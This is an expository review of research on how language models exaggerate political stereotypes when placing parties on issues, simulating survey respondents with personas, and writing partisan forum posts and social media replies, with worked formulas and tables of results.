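In both people and models, the exaggeration often starts from a real difference. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) proposes a mechanism for this in people, based on the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut described by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. When people judge a group, they give too much weight to traits that are more common in that group than in a comparison group, even if most members don't have them. For example, red hair comes to mind when people picture the Irish because about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide.

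For political parties, the measure of how representative an answer $a$ is of Republicans is the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{P(a\mid R)}{P(a\mid D)},$$

the share of Republicans who give the answer divided by the share of Democrats who do. In ANES data, the most common Republican answer about defence spending on a seven-point scale is 4, the midpoint, which 28% of them choose. The most representative answer is 6, because Republicans are 2.36 times as likely as Democrats to choose it. Someone who relies on representativeness will therefore picture Republicans as wanting much more defence spending than most of them do.

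An invented example shows how overweighting representative answers shifts the average. Suppose the answers are 1, 2 and 3. Republicans choose them in the proportions 20%, 40% and 40%, and Democrats 40%, 40% and 20%. The likelihood ratios for Republicans are 0.5, 1 and 2. One simple weighting multiplies each Republican share by its ratio and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The imagined Republicans then choose the answers in the proportions 8%, 31% and 62% (with rounding). Their average rises from 2.2 to about 2.5, and their answers vary less.

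Bordalo and colleagues describe such beliefs as having a "kernel of truth", because they exaggerate a difference that exists. The following formula expresses this:

$$\text{predicted mean}=(1+\gamma)\times\text{own mean}-\gamma\times\text{other mean}.$$

"Own mean" is the real average of the group being judged, and "other mean" is the real average of the comparison group. The formula can be rearranged so that the prediction equals the own mean plus γ times the own mean minus the other mean. If γ is 0, the prediction is correct. If γ is 1, the prediction is twice as far from the other group's real average as it should be. If γ is negative, the prediction is too close to the other group's average or on the far side of it.

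### Six models place the parties on ten issues

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, used this formula to test six chat models on ten ANES questions, on subjects including defence spending, health insurance and abortion. Nine of the questions use a seven-point scale and one uses a four-point scale. For each question, they asked the models twenty times where they would place each party. They calculated the real averages from where the parties' supporters placed themselves. They also compared the models' guesses with those of ANES respondents, who had said where they thought each party stood.

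Suppose Republicans average 4.5 on an issue and Democrats average 3.5, a gap of 1 point. With the human guessers' average γ of 0.44, the estimate for the Republican Party would be 4.5 + 0.44 × 1 = 4.94. With GPT-4's average of 0.89, it would be 5.39. With GPT-3.5's average of 1.66, it would be 6.16, which is more than halfway from Republicans' real average to the end of the scale.

These averages hide large differences between issues. The standard deviation of γ across issues was 1.16 for the human guessers, more than twice their average. Some of this comes from the formula for γ, which divides the error by the real gap between the parties' supporters. On women's rights, Republicans averaged 2.83 and Democrats 2.56. The human guessers put the Republican Party at 3.74, less than a point above its supporters' actual average, but dividing by such a small gap gives a γ of 3.26. On abortion, the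 question with the four-point scale, γ is 1.40. On the other eight issues, the human guessers' average γ is almost exactly zero.

Recomputing the results without women's rights and abortion is therefore a useful check. The table also includes the moral foundations questionnaire. Jeoung and colleagues compared the models' predictions on it with the answers of 450 Democrats and 266 Republicans, but they had no human guesses.

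| Source of the predictions | Average γ, ten issues | Standard deviation | Average γ without women's rights and abortion | Average γ, moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.16 | −0.03 | No data |
| Llama2-70b | 0.86 | 1.74 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.86 | 1.56 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.03 | 1.37 | 0.45 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.59 | 2.19 | Not reported | −0.33 |
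| Qwen2.5-72b | 0.76 | 1.75 | Not reported | 0.90 |

The check strengthens the evidence of caricature by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro, which exaggerated the Republican Party's position on issues where people on average did not. GPT-4's γ was higher than the human figure on nine of the ten issues. Gemini's averages cover one fewer issue because it refused to place the parties on government aid to Black Americans. Meta's Llama2-70b looks much more like the human guessers, because most of its exaggeration is on women's rights and abortion.

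Llama3-8b, by far the smallest of the models, is an exception. On the moral questionnaire, its average γ was negative, and it underestimated how much Republicans value authority, loyalty and purity. Its results also varied so much between questions that the average is a poor indicator of its result on any one question.

Jeoung and colleagues calculate γ only from the Republican side. The gap between the two parties is a better guide to caricature, and it can be computed for some of the models from the averages in their tables. On the nine issues with a seven-point scale, the parties' real supporters were 1.1 points apart on average. The gap was 1.5 points in the human guesses, 2.2 in Llama2-70b's answers, and 3.7 in GPT-3.5's. On health insurance, GPT-3.5's average answer for Republicans was 6.9 out of 7.

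A positive γ shows exaggeration but not what caused it, so Jeoung and colleagues also tried to measure how much the models rely on representativeness. They divided the difference between a party's predicted and real averages by a number that reflects how representative the most distinctive answers are. But a model that puts Republicans too far to the right for any reason will tend to score positive on this measure, as it does on γ, so the measure can't really separate the representativeness heuristic from other causes.

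Comparing two issues gives slightly better evidence. On the liberal–conservative scale, 6 is both the most common Republican answer and the most representative one, and the largest error among four of the models was 0.89 points. On defence spending, the most common answer is 4 but the most representative is 6, and the largest error was 2.01 points. The heuristic predicts larger errors when these answers differ, but two issues are too few to rule out other explanations.

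Chat training may also contribute. Jeoung and colleagues compared Llama2-70b with its base model. The two gave the same placement 40% of the time, and in another 25% the base model exaggerated the Republican position less. But some of this apparent moderation was inaccuracy about the parties' positions. On government aid to Black Americans, the base model put both parties at 1, the position most in favour of aid, which is clearly wrong for Republicans.

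### Prompts meant to reduce stereotyping

People who realise they are relying on a heuristic can sometimes correct for it. Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts that might have a similar effect on models. The first explained the representativeness heuristic before asking the question. The second asked the model to give reasons for its answer. The third showed the model its first answer, explained the heuristic, and asked for a revised answer.

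The results were judged with a measure called κ, which is the model's likelihood ratio for an answer divided by the share of real Republicans who gave that answer. The answer used is the one that best distinguishes Republicans from Democrats in the model's own output. A high κ is supposed to mean that the model treats a rare answer as strongly characteristic of the party. In real supporters' answers to the ANES questions, κ averages 17.8.

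All three prompts reduced κ considerably for the models with the highest scores. GPT-4's average on the ANES issues fell from 115 to 27 with an explanation of the heuristic, to 33 when it gave reasons, and to 25 when it revised its answer. According to the paper's text, the ordinary prompt consistently gave the highest κ, but its table includes exceptions. Llama3-8b rose from 10.8 to 16.9 with the explanation and to 12.4 with the request to revise. On the moral questionnaire, two of the three prompts also raised κ for Llama3-8b, and two raised it slightly for Qwen2.5-72b. Both models started below the value for real supporters, so the increases didn't necessarily make them worse.

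A bigger problem is that κ depends heavily on how consistent a model is. Suppose a model gives one number for Republicans in all twenty runs and a different number for Democrats in all twenty. Jeoung and colleagues add one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so the likelihood ratio is (20 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 21, whether the two numbers are 4 and 5 or 7 and 1. In their results, Llama2-70b always put the parties at 5 and 3 on the liberal–conservative scale, and at 7 and 3 on whether the government should guarantee jobs. The second pair is twice as far apart, but κ was 84 for the first and 86 for the second.

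A prompt that makes a model's answers vary more from run to run can therefore reduce κ without bringing the parties' predicted averages closer together. Asking for reasons could easily do this, because the model may write different reasons each time. It would be better to judge the prompts by whether they moved those averages closer to the real ones.

### Parties and their supporters

A more basic weakness of the ANES comparison is that Jeoung and colleagues compared the models' estimates of the party's position with where its supporters place themselves. Party leaders and platforms may be more extreme than the people who vote for them. If so, a model could correctly place the Republican Party at 6 on health insurance, although its supporters average 4.9, and γ would be positive without any exaggeration. Jeoung and colleagues acknowledge that supporters may disagree with their party on particular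 issues, but they still count the whole difference as exaggeration.

The human guessers answered the same question about the parties, so the mismatch affects them too. If it were the whole explanation, and people judged the parties accurately, their γ should be as high as the models', but it was much lower than that of GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. Despite the mismatch, several models' answers still place the parties further apart than survey respondents' answers do.

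The models aren't necessarily wrong, however, because the people who guessed the parties' positions may have placed them too close together. Many people know little about where the parties stand on a given issue, and if they choose the middle of the scale when unsure, the average guess will be too moderate. An accurate model would then seem to exaggerate. Settling this would require an independent measure of the parties' positions, such as expert ratings or votes in Congress.

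The survey's dates cause another problem, which comparing the models with human guessers doesn't solve. The survey file covers 1948 to 2020, and some questions have more than 15,000 Republican respondents, far too many for a single year, so the averages must combine answers from different decades. One question asks people to choose between an equal role for women and the view that a woman's place is in the home. The prompts give no year, so a model presumably answers about the parties as they have been recently. Llama2-70b and GPT-3.5 both put the Democratic Party at 1, the most egalitarian position. That seems reasonable for the party today, but the average for Democrats in the survey is 2.56. If the parties have moved apart over the decades, the models will look more extreme than both the supporters and the guessers simply because they describe a later period.

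Graham and colleagues avoided both problems by asking about a typical liberal or conservative instead of a party, and by collecting the guesses and the real answers at the same time. Their data can also be used for the human comparison that Jeoung and colleagues lacked on the moral questionnaire. Applying the γ formula to people's guesses about conservatives gives an average of about 1.0 across the five foundations. The highest figure for any of the six models is 0.90, and most are far lower. Small differences between these numbers mean little, because the two studies used different samples and one compared ideologies while the other compared parties. But on moral values, these models seem to have exaggerated no more than people do.

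## Simulated partisans who follow the party line on every issue

A simulation can place both parties accurately on every issue and still get constraint, or how strongly one opinion predicts another, wrong. Detecting this error requires several answers from the same simulated person, and judging its size requires knowing how much constraint real people show.

### How loosely real opinions hang together

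Most of what political scientists believe about constraint, the degree to which a person's opinions are connected, starts from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964). Converse argued that the opinions of politicians and activists are much more closely connected than those of the voters who support them. If a legislator is known for tax cuts and balanced budgets, you can guess that he opposes expanding welfare and very probably be right. The same guess about someone who voted for him because of the tax cuts would be close to worthless. At the time, American adults who wanted more welfare services tended to insist more on cutting taxes.

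Converse thought logic explains little of the constraint that does exist among people's opinions. The temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right in 1964, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left, who argued for it just as well. He thought a very small number of people assemble opinions into packages, and everyone else learns these packages as if their parts naturally belonged together. Many people learn which opinions go together without learning why. Others don't learn even that, and Converse found that constraint declines among the less informed.

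Experiments by Coppock and Green fit this social explanation. When they changed one of a person's attitudes, related attitudes often did not change, even among people whose opinions were consistent. Coppock and Green suggest that elites may be consistent partly because others chide them when they aren't.

If this is right, a language model learns about politics from an unusual group. People who rarely think about politics presumably rarely write about it, so the training text probably contains far more from people who know which positions go together. A model could learn these packages very well and have little evidence of how many people ignore them.

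### How much of the looseness is measurement error

Voters' opinions also seemed unstable. The Institute for Social Research at the University of Michigan summarises Converse as arguing that voters don't hold consistent opinions across issues or over time. Bang and colleagues recount that later work by Christopher Achen in 1975 and Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues in 2008 attributed part of the instability to measurement error. A person with a settled view may misread a question, or hesitate between 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale and choose differently the next time.

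Such errors also weaken the correlations between issues. Test-retest reliability measures how large they are. It is the correlation between the answers that the same people give to the same question on two occasions. If the errors on two questions are unrelated, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two questions' reliabilities. If people's underlying opinions correlate at 0.5 and each question has a reliability of 0.6, the survey will show a correlation of only 0.3.

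Question wording matters too. Rapoport (1978) describes a dispute over whether Americans' opinions had really become more constrained since the 1950s or the survey organisation had changed its questions. A simulated public should therefore be compared with real people's answers to the same questions, including their mistakes.

### Three surveys and three models

Bang and colleagues made that comparison with three US surveys:

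- In a policy survey, 622 people recruited through an online work platform answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Most answered them again ten days later.
- The 2024 General Social Survey provided 856 people from a national probability sample and 12 questions, on subjects including redistribution, guns, abortion and free speech.
- In a spending survey, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas, with one question on each.

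The researchers gave each of three models a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Two were open models of similar size, Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. These two answered each question separately, and the researchers read the probability of every possible answer. The third, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, answered only the policy survey.

A value of 1 in the table means the simulation matches the real respondents. The last row gives the range for a second sample of real people.

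| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated issues | Party gap | Within-party spread | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, policy | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma, policy | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
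| Gemma, spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT, policy | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |
| Second human sample | 0.98–1.08 | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 |

Every row shows three kinds of caricature: the gap between the parties is too wide, the spread within them is too narrow, and there is too much constraint, meaning that positions on different issues are too closely correlated. All of these distortions are too large to be due to sampling error.

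The GPT figure of 7.56 also implies that party explains at most about 13% of the variance in real respondents' answers to the policy survey, since no share of variance can exceed 100%. Knowing that a real person is a Republican therefore does little to predict their view of veterans' care, whereas party largely determines a simulated person's view.

GPT's results need some caution, because its interface gave no answer probabilities and Bang and colleagues had it answer all 14 questions in one call. GPT could therefore make each answer fit its earlier ones, which Qwen and Gemma could not do. They also set its reasoning effort to low. GPT was the most advanced model and the most distorted, but this experiment can't show how much of the distortion came from the model and how much from the method. Running Qwen or Gemma with all the questions in one prompt would help separate the two. The method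 can't be the only cause, since the two open models also produced too much constraint while answering one question at a time.

A rough check using the reliability figures suggests that measurement error is not enough to explain the result. Real people's slips weaken the correlations between their answers, so a model that never slipped would look over-constrained even if its underlying opinions were realistic. GPT's simulated people were 1.38 times as reliable as the real ones. By the formula above, this would make their correlations about 1.38 times as strong, far short of the observed 4.65. Qwen's simulated people were less reliable than real ones, which should have weakened their correlations, yet these were still 1.6 to 2.4 times the human level.

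### Why random answers look like an improvement

Researchers have several standard ways to make simulated people less uniform. They can remind the model that real people often hold mixed views, replace the short profile with a backstory, or raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more likely. Bang and colleagues tried all three and found that, on Qwen, they reduce the correlations mostly by making each simulated person answer more randomly.

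The reliability of a simulated public can be computed directly from the answer probabilities. Let $B$ be the variance between different people's average answers and $W$ the average variance of one person's answers if the model repeats the question. Then

$$R=\frac{B}{B+W}.$$

Suppose $B$ is 1, $W$ is 0.5, and people's average answers to two questions correlate at 0.6. Reliability is then 0.67, so the answers will correlate at 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4. If real answers correlate at 0.2, the simulated public is over-constrained. Raising the temperature until $W$ is 2 lowers reliability to 0.33 and the correlation to 0.2, which appears to match the real answers perfectly. But the simulated people's underlying positions are as closely correlated as before, and each person is only less likely to give the same answer twice.

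To expose this, Bang and colleagues also made the simulated people more consistent by "sharpening" their answers, which means raising the probability of each answer to a power and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100%. The next table shows the results for Qwen on the policy survey. The error measures the mismatch between the real and simulated tables of correlations. In every row, the researchers had already adjusted the answers to match the real percentages within each party, so the remaining error mainly reflects how the answers correlate.

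| Simulated people | Error in correlations | Reliability relative to real people |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| Profile, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Reminder about mixed views | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| Life story written by the model | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| Profile, sharpened | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| Reminder, sharpened | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| Life story, sharpened | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| Second human sample | 1.10 | 1.00 |

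Each of the usual remedies reduces the error a little, but the improvement disappears when the simulated people are required to be about as consistent as real ones. The remedies tested on Qwen with this survey produced reliability between 33% and 59% of the human level.

Over ten days, real respondents crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. Qwen's simulated people did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases when the researchers asked them twice, although nothing had happened in between to change their minds. This instability would mislead anyone who used a simulated public to study changes in opinion.

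Randomness doesn't explain all of the error on the other two models. Gemma gives more definite answers, and its simulated people were usually as reliable as real ones, or nearly so. The reminder reduced its error from 2.64 to 2.20 with only a small loss of reliability, so part of that improvement seems genuine, but the error was still twice that of a second human sample. GPT's simulated people were at least as reliable as real ones under every kind of persona.

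Before any adjustment, the reminder moved the parties closer together on all three models, but it also made supporters of the same party more alike. With GPT, the within-party spread fell from 41% of the human level to 33%. A model told to avoid the party line may give everyone in the party the same, more moderate answer.

### Giving simulated people lasting disagreements

Real partisans differ from each other in lasting ways. For example, a Democrat who dislikes environmental regulation will probably still dislike it next week. Bang and colleagues therefore added such differences to the persona prompts, drawing them at random without looking at any respondent's answers.

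Each simulated person first gets a level of political engagement. A quarter follow politics closely, 35% follow it somewhat and 40% rarely do. The prompt describes the last group as forming opinions issue by issue. Each person then gets a set of priorities, with tradition, self-direction, security, benevolence, achievement and universalism each rated "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important.

The researchers then specify where each simulated person disagrees with their own side. For each subject in the survey, they draw a number from a bell curve and turn it into a sentence. The person's views on taxes, for instance, may be "noticeably more conservative" than those of most people who share their general politics, "somewhat" more so, or about the same. Following Converse, the researchers make disagreements more common among people who are less engaged with politics. The most engaged have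 no stated disagreements. The middle group agrees with its own side on 48% of subjects and differs noticeably on about 5%. The least engaged agree on 19% and differ noticeably on about 47%. One simulated man is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, is somewhat more conservative than his side on climate, and is noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

Sharpening then makes each simulated person's answers consistent. If the model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to answers 2, 3 and 1, the setting used here changes them to about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. With ordinary personas, sharpening makes everyone in a party answer alike. It does less harm here because the simulated people already differ.

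Finally, the researchers calibrate the answers to the percentages of real people who chose each option. Survey organisations routinely publish such figures, but the researchers calculated theirs from the half of each survey not set aside for testing. Figures from a different sample would probably work less well. Suppose 60% of simulated Democrats choose 2 on a question and 40% choose 3, but the real figures are 45% and 55%. The adjustment takes a quarter of the probability each simulated Democrat assigned to 2 and moves it to 3. The totals then match, and any simulated Democrat who was to the left of another stays there.

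On Qwen and the policy survey, the resulting public had an error of 1.68 and 95% of human reliability. That error is no better than the ordinary profile's, but the ordinary profile had about half the reliability. It is fairer to compare methods at the same reliability, so the following table compares them at 90% of the human level.

| Model and survey | New personas | Best alternative | Second human sample |
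|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, policy | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, spending | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, policy | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Gemma, spending | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The new personas had the lowest error in all six cases, though their lead in the last case could easily be chance. The best alternative had more error than the second human sample, and the new personas removed between about a fifth and two-thirds of that excess. Bang and colleagues chose all their settings on half of the policy survey and kept them for the other two surveys, so it is unlikely that they merely tuned the method to its test.

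### Where the remedy falls short

The lasting disagreements account for most of the improvement. Without them, the error rises from 1.68 to 1.85 on Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 on Gemma. Details of the same form about hobbies and routines produce much higher error still, so the benefit doesn't come from a longer prompt. Linking disagreement to engagement, the part taken most directly from Converse, makes the simulated people more reliable but slightly increases the error in correlations on the policy survey.

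The researchers supply the disagreement themselves, so the model may contribute nothing. To test this, they shifted the ordinary persona's answer probabilities directly, without mentioning the disagreements in the prompt. At 90% of human reliability, the error on Qwen was 1.74, against 1.65 for the full method, so most of the gain on Qwen needs only arithmetic. On Gemma, the shift barely helped (an error of 2.46, against 1.70 for the full method), which suggests that the descriptions improve Gemma's simulations.

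The disagreements also don't spread to other subjects. When the prompts stated them for only three of the five subjects in the policy survey, Qwen's answers on the other two remained as closely tied to everything else as with the ordinary profile. Giving a simulated Democrat odd views on climate and banks doesn't lead the model to produce odd views on taxes, so a researcher has to name every subject in advance.

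GPT had the opposite problem. It applied a disagreement stated in a description to every question on the subject, so correlations within subjects were about twice the human level. The new personas reduced GPT's error from 3.91 to 2.47 when calibration used only overall totals, but they did worse than the alternatives when calibration was by party (2.22 against 1.91).

The need for calibration limits the method's practical value more than any of this. The main results depend on knowing how real Democrats, independents and Republicans answered the same questions, so the method is given the correct party gap. When Qwen's answers were calibrated to overall totals alone, the gap on the spending survey was only 66% of the human one, too narrow instead of too wide. Someone with a brand-new question would have neither the party breakdown nor the overall totals. Bang and colleagues say that a simulated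 public is no substitute for a survey when the aim is to learn what people think.

The new personas are still poor at predicting how people will react to a message, which is one of the more attractive uses of simulation. In the experiment behind the spending survey, news-style messages moved real people's views on the subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. They moved Qwen's ordinary personas by 0.64 and the new ones by 0.39 to 0.48, still about four or five times too much. The simulations did roughly reproduce which effects were larger and which were smaller.

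### Party, rare groups and the order of the prompt

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested far more models on a larger survey. The paper is an unfinished draft in which several sections are only headings, and the abstract mentions 18 models while one of the main tables lists 30. Most of the models are small or inexpensive. They answered 30 policy questions in the role of respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which had over 17,000 participants.

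The best model, a version of Anthropic's Claude, matched the respondent's answer 72% of the time, making 35% fewer errors than always guessing the majority opinion would. Shor and colleagues then compared how strongly each characteristic predicts real and simulated answers. They conclude that the models rely heavily on party for every issue and use the other characteristics much less accurately.

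They also placed real and simulated respondents on a single left–right dimension that summarises all 30 answers. One column in their results, which the draft doesn't define, appears to show how much the simulations exaggerated the distance between the parties. If so, the distance was too large by 120% for the typical small model and by about 260% for the typical large or cloud-based one. Excess constraint could produce this even if no single answer were too extreme, because people who lean the same way on every answer are placed near the ends of such a dimension. Larger models were better at guessing individual answers, so accuracy and this kind of exaggeration can increase together.

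Some companies promote simulation as a way to reach people who are hard to survey. Shor and colleagues reject this, and cite Black Republicans as an example of a group that models get wrong. Their figures, which are for GPT-3.5 Turbo only, support a weaker claim. For the survey's 121 Black Republicans, the simulated level of support was off by an average of 27 percentage points per question. That is a very large error, but the error for all Republicans was 30 points. The model did worse on Black Republicans at identifying the majority position, which it got right on half of the questions for them and on 80% for all Republicans. This may be because Black Republicans are more evenly divided on many issues, so an error of the same size more often puts the simulated majority on the wrong side. With only 121 people, the real percentages are also uncertain by several points.

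Every model in the draft's comparison by party had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-3.5's average error for the public as a whole was only 10 points, smaller than for any of the three party groups, which means errors in different groups partly cancelled out.

The draft's last test changed only the order of the facts in the persona prompt, with GPT-3.5 answering as the same 200 people in 100 random orders. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. That range reflects the two most extreme of the 100 runs, and the standard deviation on most questions was about 2 points. Some variation of that size could occur without any reordering if GPT-3.5 drew its answers at random. Repeating the test with a fixed order would show how much the order matters.

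### Narrow publics in Chile, France and Brazil

All of this evidence comes from the United States, where two parties organise most political disagreement. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, instead used data from 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil. Each person had used a website to make 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. Models from three open families then chose between the same pairs, given only the person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale.

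The researchers used the choices to place people and proposals on a two-dimensional map, where people who choose differently tend to be far apart. (They have applied for a patent related to the mapping method.) They made one map from the human choices and one from each model's, then aligned the maps using only the proposals. In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was 0.4% to 10.5% of the human variance, so their spread, measured as the square root of variance, was roughly 6% to 32% of the human spread. The simulated spread was also smaller in all 270 comparisons that repeated the mapping from different starting points.

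These percentages measure how far apart people are on a fitted map, across the whole public, so they aren't directly comparable with the within-party spreads in the US surveys, even though they look much worse. Some of the narrowness comes from the personas. In Chile, 87% of the participants shared their exact age, sex and left–right score with someone else. In the runs without random sampling, a model had to give people who matched on all three the same answer to the same pair of proposals.

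A small change in wording can affect the spread and the political divisions differently. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia compared which proposals divided left from right among real people and among those simulated by Qwen3-32B. The original prompt gave the left–right score as a number, such as 3 out of 10, without saying which end was left. In Chile, the correlation between the real and simulated divisions was −0.44, as if the model had often reversed the scale. Labelling the ends raised the correlation to 0.41 in Chile, from 0.49 to 0.83 in France, and from 0.41 to 0.77 in Brazil.

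The simulated people's choices matched those of their real counterparts only 3 to 4 percentage points more often on average. In Chile, the variance on the map fell from 6.2% of the human level to 1.6%, while the measured division between left and right was now about 2.7 times as large as the real one. This measure rises when people on the same side choose more alike as well as when the sides move apart, so the result is consistent with a simulated public whose choices depend almost entirely on the left–right score.

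Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed between 12% and 31% of the choices in the main experiment. The best model in the main Chilean comparison agreed with real people 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a smaller sample of choices kept for testing, ranking the proposals by popularity among real Chileans predicted 68% correctly, without using any information about the individual.

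Richer profiles might have produced more varied simulated people, though the American results give little reason to expect much from extra detail alone. To find out how much of the narrowness comes from the sparse profiles, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia propose collecting answers to the same pairs of proposals from many real people with identical profiles. A model given only that profile could reproduce the differences among those people only by answering partly at random.

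## Exaggeration in simulated political writing

Survey answers are numbers, so researchers can compare simulated and real averages directly. To judge whether a simulated forum post is a caricature, they must first turn it into a number and then compare it with a baseline, either what the model writes without a persona or what real people wrote in the same situation.

### Comparing a persona with the model's default

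Cheng and colleagues took the first approach. To test a simulated conservative on the topic of cars, for example, their method uses three sets of 100 texts from the same model. The first set comes from the prompt under test, "A conservative person posted the following comment on cars to an online forum." The second comes from the same prompt with "a person" in place of "a conservative person", which produces the model's default writing about cars. The third comes from a prompt that keeps the conservative but drops the topic, which produces the model's default portrayal of conservatives.

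The test for individuation uses a classifier trained to tell the first set from the second. The classifier works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If its accuracy on new texts is about 50%, it does no better than guessing, which means the simulated conservative writes about cars like anyone else and is not a caricature.

To measure exaggeration, they find the words that are significantly more common in the third set than in the second (perhaps "freedom" and "taxes") and those that are significantly less common (perhaps "engine" and "mileage"). Subtracting the average embedding of the car words from that of the conservative words gives a direction that runs from the topic to the persona. They then calculate how closely the texts in each set point in this direction. With $c$ as a set's average cosine similarity to the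 direction, which can run from −1 to 1, the exaggeration score is

$$\frac{c_{\text{conservative on cars}}-c_{\text{person on cars}}}{c_{\text{conservative, no topic}}-c_{\text{person on cars}}}.$$

If the three averages are 0.1 for the conservative on cars, −0.2 for the person on cars and 0.3 for the conservative with no topic, the score is (0.1 − (−0.2)) / (0.3 − (−0.2)) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The score is 0 if the conservative's posts on cars lie no closer to the persona than the default posts do, and 1 if they are as much about being conservative as the posts with no topic.

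The classifier can't identify a caricature without this second measure, because it might recognise the conservative's posts by their frequent mentions of pickup trucks, which are reasonable to mention in a post about cars. In practice, the individuation test excluded almost nothing. The classifier's average accuracy on GPT-4's texts was above 50% for all fifteen personas, and above 95% for every persona when the prompt was an interview instead of a forum post. Cheng and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the interview answers being less varied and therefore easier to recognise.

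The GPT-4 results date from 2023 and are mainly of historical interest. The conservative persona was among the five with the highest exaggeration scores in both settings, along with nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced the most exaggeration. Scores fell as the topic became more specific, from "health" to a long question about social media and mental health. In a separate test with tweets about politicians and social groups, simulated Republicans scored higher on average than simulated Democrats.

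The difference in exaggeration between uncontroversial and controversial topics was larger for conservatives and liberals than for any other persona. A simulated conservative was more likely to bring conservatism into a post about finance than to exaggerate it in a post about abortion. The result for abortion may be partly due to the method. Political language is on topic in a post about abortion, so a simulated conservative could take the most extreme position available and still get a low exaggeration score.

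The method also does not compare the simulations with what real conservatives write. A score of 0.6 would not indicate distortion if real conservatives brought politics into their posts about cars as often as the simulated ones do. The method misses some stereotypes too. When asked for a woman's forum comment with no topic, GPT-4 wrote about her new vacuum cleaner, yet the woman persona had a low exaggeration score.

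### Replying to the same posts as real people

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) compared simulated writing with real writing. They used a public dataset of 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 US presidential election and chose 1,186 users with at least 50 earlier posts in the dataset. They then had six models, a large and a small one each from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, reply to posts these users had replied to. This produced simulated counterparts for nearly all of the roughly 3,900 real replies.

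Each model received two prompts. One gave only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The other gave the user's name, bio and 30 past posts instead.

An automated stance classifier labelled every post and reply as pro-Democratic (−1), neutral (0) or pro-Republican (1). A user's leaning is the average over 50 posts. Nudo and colleagues count users above 0.25 as Republicans, those below −0.25 as Democrats, and the rest as neutral. They then define ideological consistency as

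$$1-\text{average of }\frac{|C-s|}{2},$$

where $C$ is the user's group (−1, 0 or 1) and $s$ is the label of a reply. For a Republican, a pro-Republican reply loses nothing, a neutral one loses half a point and a pro-Democratic one loses a full point. A partisan's consistency is therefore the share of replies on their own side plus half the share of neutral ones.

A partisan's consistency score is 0.5 if the replies are all neutral or evenly split between the two sides. A neutral user can't score below 0.5, because no reply is more than one step from neutral. A score near 1 is a sign of caricature only if real users score much lower, as many surely do. For example, someone with 20 pro-Republican posts, 5 pro-Democratic ones and 25 neutral ones has a leaning of 0.3 and counts as a Republican, but has a consistency score of only 0.65.

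Giving the larger DeepSeek model users' past posts as well as their political leaning made its simulated partisans more recognisable, but it also made neutral replies much rarer. When simulating Republican users, the model took the Republican side in about 45% of replies with only the leaning and in 95% with the posts added. When it simulated neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

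Nudo and colleagues call this "generative exaggeration", meaning that a model picks out a user's most noticeable traits and shows them more than the user does. But in some studies of what partisans think of the other party, more context made the simulation more accurate.

The following percentages for the three larger models are calculated from the number of replies with each label, as listed in the paper's supplement.

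| Source of the replies | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek, leaning only | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| DeepSeek, past posts | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Mistral, leaning only | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Mistral, past posts | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| Gemini, leaning only | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini, past posts | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The exception is Google's larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which often took sides even when given only the number and became slightly more neutral when given past posts. Nudo and colleagues found that, when given users' past posts, it reproduced their politics better than the other larger models did.
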